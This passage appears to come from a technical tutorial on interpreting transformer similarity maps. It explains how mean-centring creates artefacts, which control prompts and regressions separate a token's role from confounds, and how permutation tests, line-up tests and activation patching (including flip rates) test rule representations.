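Whether a correction helps depends on the model. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models. In the nine models where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, the rank measure's correlation with the reference labels was 0.053 higher than cosine's. In the other ten, even the best alternative to cosine gained only 0.001 on average.

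Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variation. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions contained useful information. On a similarity map, the same step could erase a real signal of a word's role if that signal accounts for much of the variation.

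### Patterns created by the correction

A few spike tokens can distort μ. By the earlier estimates for LLaMA2-7B, a spike token has length 2,968 and an ordinary token about 13. If one token in 128 spikes, the spikes alone give μ a length of about 23. Subtracting μ then shifts every ordinary token by about 23 in the direction opposite the spike, so two ordinary tokens that were orthogonal end up with a cosine of 0.76.

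Leaving the spike tokens out of the average avoids this. Standardisation also works fairly well, because the spikes inflate σ in the affected coordinates. If one token in 128 is a spike token, each of the two main spike coordinates has a standardised value of about 11 at a spike token and −0.09 elsewhere. If the other 4,094 coordinates are unrelated, standardisation reduces the cosine between two spike tokens from almost 1 to about 0.06.

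Subtracting the average of the prompt itself causes another artefact. The n centred states y₁ to yₙ add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. If they all have length L and their average off-diagonal cosine is c, then

0 = nL² + n(n − 1)L²c,  so  c = −1 / (n − 1)

The average cosine is −0.09 for the twelve tokens of the running example and −1 when there are only two tokens, whatever the original cosines were. A negative cell on such a map therefore doesn't show that the model represents two tokens as opposites.

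Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) found the same problem in brain research in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*. They simulated responses to faces and houses that had a correlation of 0.3, which became −1 after they subtracted the average response. In a comparison across two sets of scans, only faces originally had a distinct pattern, but after the subtraction houses matched houses as strongly as faces matched faces. They recommend working with the original data for most purposes.

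Suppose a prompt has m separators that all share the state s and n − m words that all share the state w. Subtracting the prompt's average gives

separator: ((n − m)/n)(s − w),  word: −(m/n)(s − w)

These vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Every cell comparing a separator with a word becomes −1 and every other cell becomes 1, even if s and w originally had a cosine of 0.99. The heatmap for the running example, "dog cat dog | red blue red | five nine five |", would become an uneven checkerboard with sharp edges at every bar.

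Tokens within a real group vary more. If each token also has an independent component whose length is half the distance between s and w, the cosines are 0.68 between bars, 0.14 between words and −0.43 between a bar and a word. The checkerboard is fainter but still easy to see, and it depends only on the difference between bars and words. Estimating μ from other texts avoids it.

### Control prompts for the running example

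Rescaling cannot separate causes that always occur together in the prompt. In the running example, a word's role is tied to its place in a three-word group, so the experiment needs prompts that break this link. Each control below tests one explanation but does not rule out others.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leave separators, the first token and same-token cells out of the map | The pattern consists of their dots and stripes | Effects of the separators on words that attend to them |
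| End each group with a different separator | The bars match because they are the same token | A component that marks any boundary |
| Vary the group length | Words match because they are a fixed distance apart | A response to any repeated word |
| Use new words and swap their roles between prompts | Words match because of their meanings | Effects of place within the group |
| Compare A B A with A B B | Any group of three would give the same map | A response to two identical words in a row |
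| Shuffle the words within each group | The same words in any order would give the same map | Effects of word order unrelated to the rule |
| Run an untrained copy of the model | Architecture and input are enough | Side effects of training, such as massive activations |
| Put text before the prompt | The first group differs because it comes first | Effects of the added text |

One control is to check that the model can follow the rule before drawing any map. When Yang and colleagues showed Llama 3 70B two complete groups of random tokens and the start of a third, it gave the correct third word of that last group 95% of the time. If a model can't complete "five nine" with "five" after seeing two A B A groups, its map is unlikely to show a recognised rule.

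Leaving out the bars and the first "dog" reduces the map to eight words and 56 off-diagonal cells. Four of these compare "red" with "red" or "five" with "five". Of the remaining 52, only 14 compare words in the same place in different groups. These 14 cells matter most for the question of roles, but they are easy to overlook on the full map.

However, a separator can also carry information about the rule. Yang and colleagues found that, at the separator after the incomplete group, certain heads in the middle layers predict the role of the next word. A map without separators would hide this, so it is better to draw maps with and without them and to compare separators between prompts with different rules.

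You can vary the group length by adding filler words at the start of some groups, as in "dog cat dog | well red blue red | so then five nine five |". The third word of the pattern is then three, four or five places after the last boundary. The fillers should differ, since a repeated one would add same-token cells. Fillers also make the rule harder to find, so you need to repeat the accuracy check.

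The words should also be newly assigned to roles, with each word appearing equally often in each role. If animals always fill the first role and colours the second, the map will group the words by role even if the model has not learned the rule. Each word should be a single token.

A controlled comparison of the two rules uses the same third token in both, as in "dog cat dog" (A B A) and "cat dog dog" (A B B). Yang and colleagues built four such prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens. If activations at the third token are more similar within a rule than across rules, the shared token can't be the reason. A neuron that responds to two identical tokens in a row could still explain the difference, because only A B B contains such a pair.

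Shuffling keeps the words, separators and group lengths. Each group has three possible orders, since the unrepeated word can come first, second or third. With three groups, one random shuffle in nine still follows the same rule in every group, so those shuffles should be left out. With ten groups, about one in 20,000 does.

Untrained networks are a necessary control because many methods find plausible structure in them, including the diagonal band described earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. In the paper's own example, a classifier using activations from a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy.

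A fully random network can be too weak a control, because it also lacks the offsets and spikes that training creates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests intermediate controls, such as resetting one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. For a similarity map, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the layers would show how much of the pattern comes from the vocabulary.

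Prepending text can reveal first-token effects. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3 8B that seemed to respond to pronouns. Many of the test sentences began with "I". When "1." was put in front, as in "1. I saw the cute cat", the features that had been active on "I" became active on the "1" instead, so they had been responding at least partly to being first.

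If the dark stripe at the first "dog" in the running example comes from its position, adding a prefix should make that word look more like the others. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline also spikes, so the prefix should include one. A short, neutral prefix is preferable because a long one would change the context of every word.

### A regression on the cells

Once the prompts vary enough, a regression can estimate how much each cause contributes to the map. For every pair of positions i < j, let S be the cosine:

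Sᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁·token + β₂·distance + β₃·segment + β₄·separators + β₅·role + error

The variable "token" is 1 if both positions hold the same token, "segment" is 1 if they are in the same group, "separators" is 1 if both are separators, and "role" is 1 if both are words with the same role. The coefficient β₅ is the extra similarity between words with the same role after controlling for the other variables.

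This doesn't work on the running example alone, because every pair of tokens four or eight positions apart is either two words in the same role or two bars. If each distance gets its own coefficient, the regression can't separate role from distance. If distance enters as a linear term, β₅ can be estimated, but it also includes any other effect at distances of four and eight, such as an extra positional band in GPT-2. Varying the group length solves this. Distinguishing role from place also requires A B B prompts and a separate variable for "same place".

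The untrained network's map can serve as another predictor. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, used a related correction for networks that classify images. They measured how similar the images were before entering the network, stored these values in a matrix K⁰, and subtracted the best-fitting multiple of it from the network's own similarity matrix K:

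corrected K = K − αK⁰

Before the correction, the similarity score between first layers was 0.99 for two networks with heavily randomised weights and 0.95 for a trained network and a fine-tuned one. The correction lowered these scores to 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained pair became the more similar one. For a transformer, K⁰ could be the map of the embeddings. The correction assumes that the input's effect is linear, and it can remove only what the chosen K⁰ contains.

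A simpler option is to correlate the measured map with a predicted map that has 1 for pairs of words in the same role and 0 elsewhere. With only two values, the predicted map has many ties. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends Kendall's τ_A for such predictions because more common rank correlations can favour a crude two-level prediction over the true, more detailed one. This method can't replace the regression because it doesn't control for distance or shared tokens.

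### Permutation tests that respect the groups

The usual standard errors of such a regression are too small. The running example has 66 pairs but only 12 hidden states, and each state appears in 11 pairs. If the state of "blue" is unusual, its whole row is unusual, and a standard regression counts this as 11 separate pieces of evidence.

Social scientists have the same problem with networks of people, where one very active person affects many pairs. Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, simulated message counts in which the variable of interest had no effect. A test that relied on the normal distribution still gave false positives in up to 96% of cases. That figure doesn't carry over to cosines because their data were counts between senders and receivers, but the same kind of error can occur with cosines because one token also affects many pairs.

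Their remedy shuffles the labels of the people, which moves each row together with its column. The shuffled matrix keeps the dependence between cells in the same row. To test one variable while allowing for the others, the procedure has four steps:

1. Predict the variable of interest from the other variables and keep the residual.
2. Shuffle the rows and columns of the residual matrix together.
3. Fit the regression again with the shuffled residual and the other variables unchanged.
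4. Repeat this many times and compare the original coefficient, divided by its standard error, with the shuffled results.

Shuffling token labels needs a further restriction because tokens have a fixed order. Winkler, Webster and colleagues explain in *Multi-level block permutation* (2015) that a test should use only rearrangements that preserve the dependence in the data. A free shuffle would put the label "third word" on a bar, which would not resemble any real prompt.

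Shuffling role labels only within groups gives 36 different role matrices for the running example, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. But this shuffle wrongly assumes that first, middle and third words are interchangeable when the rule has no effect, even though their positions differ. Swapping whole groups keeps each word's position within its group, but it leaves the role matrix unchanged, so it can't test whether the rule has an effect.

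Matched pairs of prompts are a better unit for a permutation test. Both prompts in a pair use the same words, but one follows the pattern A B A and the other A B B. The test randomly swaps the two rule labels within pairs. Its statistic is the average similarity between states at the third word for prompts with the same rule, minus the average for prompts with different rules. Ten pairs give 512 distinct labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. A significant result shows that the states depend on word order, but it doesn't show whether the model has represented a rule or detected adjacent repeats.

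### The line-up test

You can test the impression that a map looks structured. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describes the line-up protocol, in which an observer who has not seen the data picks the most unusual of m plots. One plot shows the real data, and the others show data generated without the effect. If the effect is absent, the observer has a 1/m chance of picking the real plot, which is 5% for 20 plots.

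More observers make the test more sensitive. In an example from *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 people picked the real plot out of 20, which gave a p-value of 0.017. If each person had guessed independently, the probability of at least 11 correct choices would have been about 0.001. But people who see the same line-up don't guess independently, since many of them can pick the same odd-looking null plot.

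For the running example, the null maps should come from the same trained model and layer, with new words and shuffled groups. Maps from an untrained network would lack the stripes that spike tokens produce, so an observer could pick out the real map without noticing anything about roles. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) notes that it can be difficult to create null plots that match the real one in every irrelevant respect.

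Several details could give the answer away:

- The repeated words brighten different cells in A B A groups than in shuffled ones. Blanking only those cells would also reveal the order, so every map should omit all cells within groups.
- Automatic colour scaling could give the real map a different contrast. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that colouring the real data differently builds the difference into the plot, so it is no longer possible to test for it. All the maps need the same fixed scale.
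- The researcher who chose the layer has already seen the map and can't be an observer.

A correct choice shows that the real map looks different from the null maps, but it doesn't show how. The observer may have noticed a brighter background, for example.

### Changing the states and watching the prediction

The tests so far examine what the hidden states contain. In a causal test, researchers change a hidden state and check whether the model's prediction follows the rule the new state should represent.

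Yang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. With the words of the running example, the two prompts would be:

- Recipient, A B A: "dog cat dog | red blue red | five nine"
- Donor, A B B: "cat dog dog | blue red red | nine five"

Both prompts have "five" as the correct next word, and the third words of their complete groups, "dog" and "red", are also the same. If the activations at those words encode the rule, copying them from the donor should make the recipient follow A B B and predict "nine". Copying a finished answer would still give "five", so this design avoids the problem that complicated the transfer between grid and ring prompts.

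The size of the effect is

s = [f*(nine) − f*(five)] − [f(nine) − f(five)]

Here f and f* are the model's scores for a word before and after patching. If "five" leads "nine" by 4 before patching and "nine" leads by 2 afterwards, s is 6. If "five" still leads by 1 afterwards, s is 3, although the prediction hasn't changed. A positive s therefore shows that patching influenced the model, but not necessarily that it changed the answer.

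In Llama 3 70B, this effect appeared in early layers at the third words and in middle layers at the final separator. When Yang and colleagues switched off the heads with the highest scores, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all the heads were switched off. They used 20 prompts for each of these tests and patched only prompts the model had answered correctly.

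Li and Webb used a stricter measure. They averaged the state of the third word over 1,000 A B A prompts and over 1,000 A B B prompts with the same words, which gives the vectors e_ABA and e_ABB. In a new A B A prompt, they replaced the state z of that word with

z − e_ABA + e_ABB

in every layer at once. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer of the opposite rule.

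A model can predict accurately and still have a low flip rate. When Li and Webb trained small transformers on data in which each token always played the same role, the models were almost perfect on similar test prompts, but their flip rate was near 0%. The flip rate was 98% when tokens could play either role. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models that learned two rules generalised well but had a flip rate of only 5%, compared with 95% for models that learned ten. Correct predictions alone therefore don't show that a model represents a token's role separately from the token itself.

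With the smaller vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply when training continued long after accuracy was high. A simple network without attention also reached a 100% flip rate, so a high rate doesn't show which mechanism computes the role. A low rate is also ambiguous, because the model may store the rule at another position or in a form that adding a vector doesn't change.

These tests also need controls. Using a random vector of the same length shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the prediction. Copying from a donor with the same rule but different words shows whether the prediction changes for reasons other than the rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that other pathways can compensate when researchers remove a component, so the answers may stay the same even if the model used that component. Patching can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't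 normally use, which makes a component look more important than it is.

The same approach can test the pattern on the map directly. If the bars form a bright lattice, you can find the component they share, replace it with its average over ordinary text, and run the remaining layers. (Setting it to zero could damage the model for unrelated reasons, as it did with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.) If the lattice fades but the model still completes "five nine" with "five", the model didn't need the lattice to follow the rule, although it may have had a backup mechanism. If the model starts to make mistakes, only a shift to "nine", rather than to unrelated words, would suggest that the component carried the rule. A matching test on A B B prompts should then produce the opposite change.
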